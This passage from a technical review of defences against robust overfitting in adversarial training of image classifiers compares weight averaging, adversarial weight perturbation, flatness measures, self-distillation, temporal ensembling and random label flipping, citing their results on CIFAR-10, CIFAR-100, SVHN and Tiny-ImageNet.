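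In Pan's experiments on catastrophic overfitting, the raw weights collapsed within 100 batches, while a slow average of them, with $\tau = 0.9995$, kept its robust error under PGD-10 between 54% and 56%. In 11 published CIFAR-10 runs where the raw weights collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and did not collapse during training in the other seven. Pan attributes this to random movements of the weights cancelling out in an average, whereas steady drift in one direction moves the average too. That would also explain why averaging only postpones robust overfitting, in which the weights keep moving towards lower loss on the training images for a hundred epochs.

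### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) changes the training itself. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* introduced it in 2020 by adding a second attack, aimed at the weights, to the attack on the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i), y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ in every layer } l.$$

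Each image in a batch has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all of them share the same weight perturbation $v$. Training therefore favors weights whose loss stays low even after the most harmful small change to the whole network.

The limit on $v$ is proportional to the size of each layer's weights. If a layer's weights have length 10 and $\gamma = 0.005$, the perturbation can have length at most 0.05. A fixed limit would be arbitrary, because in a network with ReLU activations one can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output.

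One training step goes as follows:

1. PGD-10 attacks the images in the batch, using the current weights.
2. A single gradient step moves $v$ from zero in the direction that raises the average loss on those attacked images. The program then shrinks $v$ in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. The program computes the gradient at the perturbed weights $\theta + v$, but applies it to the original ones: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta+v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

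This adds about 8% to training time, and extra rounds of the weight attack improved the results very little. AWP still appears in recent work. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models that combine images and text, describes the same two updates.

### What each method recovers

The fairest comparison is in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which trained every method for 200 epochs and tested both the best and the final checkpoint with AutoAttack at radius 8/255. It chose the best checkpoint using held-out images attacked with PGD-20. The results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, are for a PreAct ResNet-18. Differences are calculated from the unrounded figures.

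| Dataset and network | Method | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD training | 52.5 | 57.7 | 5.2 | – |
| | Averaging | 50.1 | 56.2 | 6.1 | −3.7 |
| | AWP | 49.9 | 50.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | PGD training | 48.1 | 54.1 | 6.1 | – |
| | Averaging | 47.4 | 53.7 | 6.3 | −5.6 |
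| | AWP | 46.7 | 46.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training | 75.2 | 80.2 | 5.0 | – |
| | Averaging | 74.2 | 79.5 | 5.3 | −4.3 |
| | AWP | 74.8 | 75.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD training | 82.7 | 85.8 | 3.1 | – |
| | Averaging | 80.5 | 84.4 | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| | AWP | 81.9 | 81.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Weight averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. Its final models are all worse than the best checkpoint of plain training. Its robust test error also rises slightly more between the best and final checkpoints than it does in plain training, because averaging produces a better best checkpoint. With AWP, this rise almost disappears in all four settings. Early stopping would also have achieved most of AWP's improvement over the final models of plain training.

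Averaging and AWP perform much more similarly when the averaged run is also stopped early. At the best checkpoints, averaging beats plain training by 2.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.2 points in the order of the table, and AWP beats it by 2.6, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging also has lower error on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, the early-stopped average misclassified 16.5% of them, compared with 18.4% for the early-stopped plain model and 19.4% for AWP's final model. Users who are willing to save checkpoints can therefore gain about as much from averaging as from AWP, with less computation.

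The size of AWP's gain depends a lot on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a final error of 69.7% under PGD-20 with AWP, and 72.8% at the best checkpoint of plain training. Wang and colleagues found 69.9% and 70.3%, respectively. AWP's gain beyond early stopping is thus 3.1 points in the first paper and 0.4 in the second, and nearly all of the difference comes from the plain training results.

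AWP does not always prevent the late rise either. On SVHN under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, its robust error rose from 40.9% to 44.1%, though the final error was still 2.5 points lower than with early stopping. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, its error rose by 4.8 points late in training, compared with 1.8 for plain training. But AWP's best checkpoint had a much lower error, so its final error was still 0.9 points lower than with early stopping.

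Wang and colleagues improved the results of weight averaging by limiting how much the models being averaged deteriorated. They halved the learning rate instead of cutting it tenfold. The averaged model's robust test error then rose only slightly late in training, and its best checkpoint improved. Rice, Wong and Kolter had found that such a mild cut made the best checkpoint worse when the weights were not averaged. A plausible reason for the difference is that averaging already removes much of the noise that a large cut would remove.

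Their full method, ReBAT, combines a milder learning-rate cut with a penalty for disagreement between the current model's predictions and the averaged model's. Its final models beat early stopping by 3.7, 2.9, 2.5 and 2.5 points in the four settings, more than AWP in each. The penalty also gives the network softer targets than the labels alone, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to weight smoothing. Neither can those in the joint experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which smoothed both weights and logits.

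### The flatness explanation

Researchers usually explain both methods by the shape of the loss around the final weights. New images shift the loss surface, and this raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. If the robust training loss rises as $c\,u^2$ at a distance $u$ from its minimum, and the test loss has the same shape but its minimum lies 0.1 away, then the test loss at the training minimum is $0.01c$ above its lowest value. That is 0.02 for a flat minimum with $c = 2$, and 2 for a sharp one with $c = 200$.

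Smoothing the weights has some theoretical support from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which caps a model's expected test error at the sum of its training error, the average increase in training error under random weight perturbations, and a complexity term. AWP minimizes the increase in the worst direction, which is at least as large as the average increase. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, called this link to the bound loose. They instead penalized the curvature of the loss in the network's last layer, and reported robust error 2.7 points lower than the best competing method's for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

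Measuring flatness is harder than it sounds. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, doubled or halved the scale of a network's weights in a way that left its robust error at 62.8%. A common measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, went from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936. They therefore defined flatness using perturbations relative to each layer's size, as AWP does:

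$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\delta} \ell\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] - \max_{\delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big), \qquad \|\nu_l\| \le \xi\,\|\theta_l\|.$$

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the average amount by which random perturbations of the weights raise robust loss on test images, so a lower value means a flatter minimum. They averaged over ten perturbations, each changing a layer's weights by up to half their length ($\xi = 0.5$). For a worst-case version, they searched for the most harmful perturbation within a much smaller limit, $\xi = 0.00075$.

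In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many methods and settings, flatness worsened during each overfitting run as the robust test loss rose. Across all models, average-case flatness correlated with robust test loss at 0.85, compared with only 0.54 for worst-case flatness, the kind that AWP targets.

These correlations are with robust loss, and robust error only partly tracks that loss. Giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of about 2.3, and the overfitted baseline had a loss of around 4 on attacked test images. Above 2.3, lowering the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident without making them right. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, nearly halved the flatness value from 1.21 to 0.65, but lowered the final robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%.

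Stutz and colleagues also sorted 19 of their models by final robust error under AutoAttack, measured on 1,000 test images. Their group averages fit the late rise much better than they fit the best checkpoint:

| Final robust error | Average-case flatness (lower is flatter) | Final (%) | Early-stopped (%) | Late rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | 0.40 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.7 |
| 57% to 60% | 0.69 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 2.7 |
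| 60% or more | 1.21 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |

At the end of training, the flattest group is 6.7 points better than the sharpest. With early stopping, the difference between them is 0.8 points, and the middle group is the worst. The flatness of a final model is thus a good indicator of how much it has overfitted, but a very poor one of how well the same method could have done with early stopping.

### Cause or by-product

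AWP acts on flatness directly and removes the late rise in robust test error, but it also makes the network fit the training images less closely. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, robust training error ended at 10.7% with plain training and 43.1% with AWP. Either the flatness or the looser fit could have prevented the late rise, so AWP's success isn't good evidence that flatness causes robustness.

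Their other results suggest that the explanation is how closely a model fits its training data. Of the 19 models, nine ended with a robust training error of 30% or more, and all nine have a flatness value of 0.50 or less. The other ten had robust training errors below 21% and flatness values of 0.57 or more, so flatness and training error divide the models into the same two groups. Among the nine that fitted less, flatness also predicts robustness poorly. The flattest was trained with Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, and it had the highest robust test error of the nine, at 58.6%. A model trained with a stronger form of augmentation was much less flat and had a robust test error of 54.0%.

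Weight averaging also fits the flatness account poorly. In the same experiments, it lowered the final robust error from 62.8% to 60.0%, but the average-case flatness measure rose from 1.21 to 1.28, which means the minimum was slightly sharper. The worst-case measure improved a little, from 6.48 to 5.98. The gain in that run therefore did not come from a clearly flatter minimum, which makes the ensemble explanation more plausible.

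*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tests this more directly by replacing AWP's adversarial weight perturbations with random ones. When the random perturbations were as large as the weights, the loss surface became about as flat as under AWP with $\gamma = 0.005$, but robust test error got worse because the perturbations kept the network from learning the training images. AWP shows the same trade-off. Its loss surface was flattest and its robust generalization gap smallest at $\gamma = 0.02$, but robust error rose on both training and test images. Among the training methods the paper compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the lowest robust test error.

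So flatness is not enough on its own. According to the AWP paper, it should help only if the network has also fitted the training images well. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat and large ones made it much worse. It attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and goes on to limit the weight attack to small-loss examples.

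More recent theory weakens the link further. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for the sharpness of the loss in the layer that produces the logits. For one image it is

$$\|w\|^2 \, \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \, \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $w$ stands for that layer's weights, $p_j$ for the predicted probabilities and $\phi_i$ for the features that enter the layer. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes it is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.02 when it gives one class 99%, whether or not that class is correct. A confidently wrong model therefore sits in a flat region, and Walter and colleagues found that attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions and into such flat ones. They proved that flatness protects an image only against changes within a limited neighbourhood. Their measure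 describes curvature at a single point, while Stutz and colleagues perturbed the weights by up to half their length, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, cite studies in which flatness correlated poorly with robust generalization, and some in which sharper minima had smaller robust generalization gaps. They propose multiplying curvature by the size of the weights in each layer, and report that the resulting index closely follows the gap during training. The gap also widens when training error falls, so it is just as hard to tell flatness from fitting with this index. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2026), the same researchers wrote that existing work still had not satisfactorily explained the mechanism behind robust overfitting.

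## Smoothing the logits and the labels

Weight smoothing seems to work largely by keeping a network from fitting its attacked training images too closely. Logit smoothing is meant to do the same by training the network on softened labels, which don't assign full certainty to one class. A well-tuned version removes nearly all of the late rise in robust test error on CIFAR-10, but its final model beats early stopping by only about 1.5 points.

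### Soft labels and distillation

The softmax function turns a network's logits $z$ into probabilities, and a number called the temperature, $T$, controls how evenly it spreads them:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or truck, and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 0, respectively. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

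Ordinary training compares the network's probabilities with a one-hot label, which is (1, 0, 0) for the cat. Knowledge distillation instead uses the probabilities from a network trained earlier, the teacher, to train a new network, the student. In self-distillation, the two have the same architecture. Many versions blend the teacher's probabilities with the one-hot label:

$$\text{soft label} = \lambda\, p^{\text{teacher}}(T) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}.$$

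With $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cat's label becomes (0.833, 0.122, 0.045).

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label. A one-hot label therefore keeps pushing the cat logit up relative to the others, however confident the network is. With the soft label, this stops once the cat logit is 1.9 above the dog logit.

The teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Label smoothing is a simpler technique that doesn't use this information. It takes a small share of probability from the correct class and divides it equally among the others, so every cat might get the label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

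### Distillation combined with weight averaging

Chen and colleagues smoothed the logits and the weights in the same run. They smoothed the weights by averaging them during training, and the logits by using a loss that AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes as a weighted sum of three parts: the usual adversarial training loss, distillation from an adversarially trained teacher, and distillation from a normally trained one. In the example command they published with their code, the adversarially trained teacher is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, so the recipe includes early stopping of the teacher but not of the student.

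The combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68. These ranges cover five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and training with PGD, TRADES and FGSM. Chen and colleagues also tested their models with adversarial examples made on other networks, which can expose gradient masking because making them doesn't require the defended model's gradients.

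Their abstract does not name the baseline checkpoint, but later experiments make it fairly clear. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the whole recipe, and also with the robust teacher alone at the same settings ($T = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$). They measured robust test error with AutoAttack at radius 8/255:

| Training | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
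|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.65 | 58.58 | 5.93 | – |
| Robust teacher only | 51.24 | 53.67 | 2.43 | −1.02 |
| Both teachers and weight averaging | 50.02 | 50.11 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

The full recipe's final model has a robust error 8.5 points lower than plain training's final model and 2.5 points lower than plain training's best checkpoint. A published range of gains that ends at 2.03 points makes sense only if the gains are measured against the best checkpoint. The gain on clean images also depends on the baseline. In this experiment, the full recipe's clean error was 2.9 points lower than the early-stopped model's, but only 0.6 points lower than the final plain model's. Most of the gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from avoiding the loss caused by early stopping.

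Used alone, neither smoothing technique beats early stopping in these experiments. With only the robust teacher, the final model is 1.0 points worse than the plain run's best checkpoint. With only weight averaging, it ended 3.7 points worse in the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues on the same type of network. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that averaging helps most when successive models stay about equally good. One likely reason the techniques work so much better together is therefore that distillation slows the deterioration that would otherwise spoil the average. The second teacher may also contribute, since the table does not separate its effect from the effect of averaging.

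### Why the usual labels may be wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang argue that soft labels help because adversarial training gives attacked images partly wrong labels. Suppose everyone calls a certain photograph a cat. An attack then adds faint features of a dog, and one viewer in ten would now call it a dog, but training still labels it "cat". If the attack does this to every image in the dataset, the effect resembles having 10% wrong labels, even though no single image has changed much.

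To make this precise, they write $P(Y\,|\,x)$ for the true label distribution of an image, meaning the probability of each class given what the image shows. The total variation distance between two such distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Between (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) it is 0.1. The proof then has three steps:

1. An attack lowers the true probability of the original class, which moves the attacked image's true distribution away from the clean one by some minimum distance.
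2. The attacked image keeps the clean image's label, so the labels still follow the old distribution.
3. The share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the distribution that the labels follow and the true one, apart from a sampling error.

The result is a lower bound on $p_e$, the share of wrong labels in the attacked training set:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

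Here $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, so $1-q$ measures how ambiguous those images are. $L$ limits how fast this probability can change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the probability's smallest and largest curvature within the radius $\epsilon$. The lower bound on label noise grows with the attack radius and the ambiguity of the clean images, and is reduced by one correction for curvature and another for chance. It holds with probability $1-\delta$ for $N$ images. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction for chance is only 0.006.

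The proof assumes that the clean labels follow the true distribution and that the attack takes one gradient step against a classifier that outputs the true probabilities. It also requires $\sigma_m$ to be above zero, which is a strong requirement because it means the true probabilities curve in every direction of image space, including directions no viewer would notice. For attacks on a real network, Dong, Liu and Shang prove a weaker bound that subtracts further terms for the distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones.

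The bound is also uninformative in some important cases. If every clean image is unambiguous, $q$ equals 1, the first term vanishes and the bound falls below zero. Even with some ambiguity, it can be positive only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $2(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$. These constants are unknown for real photographs because the true probabilities are unknown. The theorem therefore shows how label noise can arise, but doesn't estimate how much there is on CIFAR-10.

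### A control with Gaussian noise

Dong, Liu and Shang altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once each with an attack on an adversarially trained classifier, then used ordinary training to fit a Wide ResNet-28-5 to these fixed images. Test error fell and then clearly rose when the attack radius was 16/255, but did not rise when the radius was zero. Overfitting can therefore appear without an attacker that adapts to the network during training.

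For the control, they replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, which degrades an image without pushing it towards another class. They raised the noise radius as far as 80/255 to make the test error comparable, and still saw no overfitting. This shows that not every large disturbance of the images causes overfitting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Unlike random noise, an attack depends on the label and exploits patterns that a particular classifier responds to. A network might overfit to those patterns for reasons unrelated to label noise.

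The evidence on larger radii is also mixed. The first term of the bound grows with the radius, which fits the weak late rise that several teams saw at small radii. Above 8/255, Wei, Guo and Wang found that the late rise shrank, while *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported that robust overfitting became more severe up to 16/255. Neither result is decisive, because the squared curvature term in the bound could account for either.

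### Tuning the teacher's labels

If the original labels are too certain, the natural remedy is to replace them with better estimates of the true probabilities. Dong, Liu and Shang adversarially train one network, the teacher, then train a second network of the same type on a blend of the one-hot labels and the teacher's probabilities for the attacked images. They prove that when the teacher predicts the right class, some temperature brings its probabilities closer to the true ones. Changing the temperature can't change which class the teacher ranks first, so mixing in the one-hot label can help when the teacher is wrong.

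They choose $T$ and $\lambda$ automatically by searching for the pair that minimizes the average negative log-probability of the correct class on attacked held-out images. This quantity is lowest when the probabilities match the true ones. Using the correct answers as the one-hot part of the blend would make the search trivial, so for the held-out images they replace that part with the probabilities of a second network that has overfitted the training set.

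The method has to use the same temperature and $\lambda$ for every image. To check that this is reasonable, they built a dataset of blended images whose true probabilities were arguably known from the blending proportions. The best temperature for each correctly classified image was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best $\lambda$ for each misclassified image was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

The search on CIFAR-10 gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The table shows robust test error under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18:

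| Dataset | Training | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 52.65 | 58.58 | 5.93 | – |
| | Tuned self-distillation | 50.95 | 51.20 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 75.21 | 80.25 | 5.04 | – |
| | Fixed self-distillation | 74.23 | 76.42 | 2.19 | −1.21 |
| | Tuned self-distillation | 73.64 | 73.76 | 0.12 | 1.45 |
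| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain | 82.80 | 84.60 | 1.80 | – |
| | Fixed self-distillation | 82.14 | 82.82 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| | Tuned self-distillation | 81.71 | 81.61 | −0.10 | 1.19 |

On CIFAR-10, tuned self-distillation lowers the final robust test error by 7.38 points. Early stopping alone recovers 5.93 of those points, so self-distillation adds 1.45. The final self-distilled model also keeps most of the benefit of long training on clean images. Its clean error is 15.5%, compared with 17.3% for the early-stopped plain model and 15.1% for the final plain model. Self-distillation requires a complete adversarial training run for the teacher before the student's training can begin.

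The gain beyond early stopping is similar on other networks, at 1.42 points for a Wide ResNet-34-10 and 2.03 for VGG-19. The gain disappears when TRADES replaces PGD training. The late rise in robust test error still falls from 2.97 to 0.36 points, but the final model is 0.11 points worse than the best checkpoint of plain TRADES.

The fixed and tuned settings give the cat in the earlier example similar labels, (0.833, 0.122, 0.045) and (0.805, 0.155, 0.040) respectively. The difference is much larger for an image the teacher misclassifies. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, a blend with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises this to 0.60, and one with $\lambda = 0.8$ to only 0.36. The fixed settings therefore still train the student towards confidence on images the teacher misclassifies, which may explain why more than two points of the late rise remain with these settings on CIFAR-10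 and CIFAR-100.

Other researchers have linked robustness to less confident predictions. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2024), for example, Wu, Wang and Chen observed that robust models tend to produce smoother probabilities.

#### Adding weight averaging back in

Tuning matters much less once weight averaging and the second teacher are in use. When Dong, Liu and Shang put the tuned settings into the full recipe from Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the final error fell only from 50.11% to 49.95%. This raised the recipe's gain beyond early stopping from 2.54 to 2.70 points. Tuned self-distillation alone gained 1.45 points, so the two improvements largely overlap.

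The full recipe does not work equally well everywhere. On SVHN, its final error was 53.54% with the fixed settings, 1.37 points worse than the best checkpoint of plain training, and 49.91% with tuned settings, 2.26 points better than that checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, the late rise in error returned when the recipe used the weight-averaging settings of Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, with a decay rate of 0.999. The rise was about one point with the fixed teacher settings and 0.1 points with the tuned ones. Good labels thus make the result less sensitive to the weight-averaging settings.

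### Memorizing one-hot labels

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reached a related explanation, starting from the finding that large networks can memorize wrong labels even under attack. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 with random labels reached almost 100% accuracy on its attacked training images. PGD training did not converge, apparently because its gradients changed too abruptly from step to step, but it converged when training began with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

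They attribute robust overfitting to training images that lie naturally close to the border between two classes. An attack can move such an image to a point where no classifier should be certain, but the one-hot label still trains the network to be certain. The network learns the easier images first. After the learning-rate cut, it starts to memorize the difficult ones with their unsuitable labels and becomes less robust on new images.

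They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting does not occur at small radii, where attacks can change images only slightly. Second, the same images have high loss in different networks. For two networks trained from different random starts, the rankings of all training images by loss under attack had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, so the networks agreed on the order of more than 90% of image pairs. Difficulty therefore does not depend on the luck of one run, but this doesn't show that the labels are unsuitable, because a difficult image can still have an unambiguous label. It also doesn't show that memorizing these images causes the late rise in robust test error.

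#### Temporal ensembling

The remedy that Dong, Xu and colleagues propose needs no separate teacher. For each training image, the program keeps a running average of the network's past predictions and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \eta = 0.9.$$

It then adds a penalty $w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\|^2$ to the loss on the attacked image $x_i'$, where $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. The weight $w$ grows to 30 during training.

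This penalty is strong. Suppose the network's past predictions for an image of a cat average (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its new prediction is (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). The cross-entropy falls by 0.46, but at full weight the penalty rises by 5.9. The network can become confident about an image early in training, while $w$ is small, but a sudden jump in confidence after the learning-rate cut raises the penalty far more than it lowers the cross-entropy.

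They compared temporal ensembling with other methods on a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. One of these, self-adaptive training, gradually replaces the labels with the network's own averaged predictions. Robust test error is again under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) | Clean test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
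| PGD training | 52.26 | 58.16 | 5.90 | – | 15.18 |
| Label smoothing | 50.98 | 55.61 | 4.63 | −3.35 | 14.84 |
| Self-adaptive training | 49.79 | 50.27 | 0.48 | 1.99 | 18.14 |
| Chen and colleagues' recipe | 49.58 | 50.17 | 0.59 | 2.09 | 14.74 |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.41 | 50.38 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 17.21 |

Three different ways of softening the labels image by image end within a quarter of a point of one another. Under PGD-10, temporal ensembling improves on early stopping by 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for the recipe from Chen and colleagues, but that lead disappears under AutoAttack. Temporal ensembling also has about one point more clean error than early stopping, so it loses one of the main benefits of training to the end. On SVHN, its improvement over early stopping is larger, at 4.0 points.

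Uniform label smoothing, by contrast, leaves most of the late rise in robust test error. *Soften to Defend* (2024) likewise found that plain soft labels reduced robust overfitting only slightly. If one-hot labels caused the problem only by training the model to be too confident, lowering the target confidence equally for every image should have helped more.

### Adding noise on purpose

The results in *NoiLIn* are harder to reconcile with either account. Zhang, Xu and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels at every training step and found that the late rise in robust test error shrank. If label noise causes robust overfitting, adding more of it should make the overfitting worse.

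Adversarial training uses each label twice, once to compute the attack and once to update the weights, and the effect of flipped labels depends greatly on which step uses them. When only the attack used flipped labels, clean error fell but robust error rose. An attack on a cat picture labeled "truck" moves the image away from the truck class, which often leaves it still classified as a cat, so the network trains on images that are no longer adversarial. When the weight update used flipped labels, robust error at the end of training was lower, and it fell further as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%.

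The full method flips labels for both purposes and adjusts the amount during training. It begins with 5% of the labels, chosen afresh in every epoch. Whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines over a ten-epoch window, it multiplies the share by 1.1, up to a limit of 60%. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Method | Best (%) | Final (%) | Late rise (points) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) |
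|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.91 | 56.70 | 4.79 | – |
| Label smoothing, fixed at 0.1 | 51.40 | 56.56 | 5.16 | −4.65 |
| Label smoothing on NoiLIn's schedule | 51.32 | 54.77 | 3.45 | −2.86 |
| NoiLIn | 51.26 | 52.07 | 0.81 | −0.16 |

Random label flips remove most of the late rise in robust error, but the final model is no better than an early-stopped one. The same is true of a Wide ResNet-32-10, where the late rise falls from 5.77 to 1.88 points and the final model is 0.44 points worse than the early-stopped one. When NoiLIn was added to a combination of TRADES and AWP, the final robust error only matched that of the early-stopped baseline, but clean error fell by 2.65 points.

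Flipping 20% of the labels at random among three classes gives a cat an average label of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the same label that smoothing would use. Because the cross-entropy is linear in the label, the average gradient is also the same. But smoothing with the same schedule left 3.45 points of late rise, while NoiLIn's random flips left 0.81. The softness of the average label therefore can't explain NoiLIn's effect, so the randomness of the flips must matter.

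Distinguishing noise that stays the same from noise that changes could reconcile the findings. A network can memorize a copied label because it is wrong in the same way in every epoch, whereas a flipped label is gone by the next epoch, so memorizing it brings no lasting reduction in the loss. Consistent with this, Dong, Xu and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily as they permanently replaced more labels with random ones. Changing noise could also disrupt memorization of the permanent errors by repeatedly pushing the network away from what it has fitted.

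Zhang, Xu and colleagues favor data diversity as the explanation for the benefit, since flipping labels shows the network a different version of the training set in each epoch. They tracked 30 images over 120 epochs and found that losses and gradients varied more with flipped labels. But changing an image's label is bound to change its loss, so this variation doesn't show why the noise helps. Their result is compatible with harmful label noise in ordinary adversarial training. However, the success of a remedy that softens labels is not enough to show that such noise exists, because the remedy may work by making images harder to memorize, whether or not the original labels were wrong.

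### When a robust teacher makes a worse student

A teacher's soft labels do not always help. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* repeated self-distillation with two teachers from the same kind of training run, one from the best checkpoint and one from the last. The best-checkpoint teacher reduced robust overfitting in the student, and the last-checkpoint teacher made it worse. The effects of larger, more robust teachers from other sources were just as unpredictable.

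The paper attributes the difference to training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. The researchers trained 60 models per architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each model at its peak robust accuracy. Under attack, all 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, compared with 1,559 for Wide ResNet-34-10. Many of the difficult images are therefore difficult only for smaller networks, which counts against bad labels as the whole explanation. A larger network can also memorize more, but that is a less likely explanation because each model was tested before its robust test error rose late in training.

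A confident teacher pushes the student to memorize these images. Consider two classes, and let $s$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct one. The gradient of the distillation loss is $s - q$. If the student cannot detect the feature that identifies an image, $s$ starts at about 0.5. If the teacher cannot detect it either, $q$ is also about 0.5, so the gradient is about zero and the image has little effect on the student. A larger teacher that can detect the feature has $q$ close to 1. The gradient then stays near −0.5 until $s$ rises, and the student can only raise $s$ by memorizing the accidental details of that image.

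The paper proves this for a simplified two-layer student, assuming that its weights cannot respond to the hidden feature. The student learns the feature available to it with either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, robust test error on new images that contain the learnable feature tends to zero. With the confident teacher, it stays at about one half or higher, because an attack can exploit the memorized details. The theorem covers only a handful of unlearnable training images, a number that may grow no faster than the logarithm of the image dimension, whereas about 10% were unlearnable for ResNet-18. Given these limits, the theorem is best read as showing that the mechanism can work.

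The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 are closer to practice. Plain PGD training and distillation from a confident teacher both overfitted more as unlearnable images replaced a larger share of a learnable training set, up to 20%. With an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable, and the student never fitted all of its attacked training images.

The paper then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. It measured their uncertainty on unlearnable images by entropy, which is zero for complete certainty and grows as the probabilities spread out:

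| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Average late rise (points) | Average final error under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 7.23 | 59.3 |
| 1.882 | 0.53 | 49.4 |

Distillation from the confident teacher prevented almost no robust overfitting, even though that teacher was highly robust. The students' final error was about as high as with plain training in the experiments above. Across a wider collection of public models, a student's robust accuracy correlated negatively with its teacher's robust accuracy and positively with its teacher's entropy on these images.

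These two teachers differ in size, training data and training method as well as in entropy, so the table can't show how much of the 6.7-point difference in late rise comes from uncertainty. The correlation across many teachers has the same weakness, since models trained in similar ways may share other traits. A more decisive experiment would vary a single teacher's confidence only on the unlearnable images.

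## Removing or reweighting training examples

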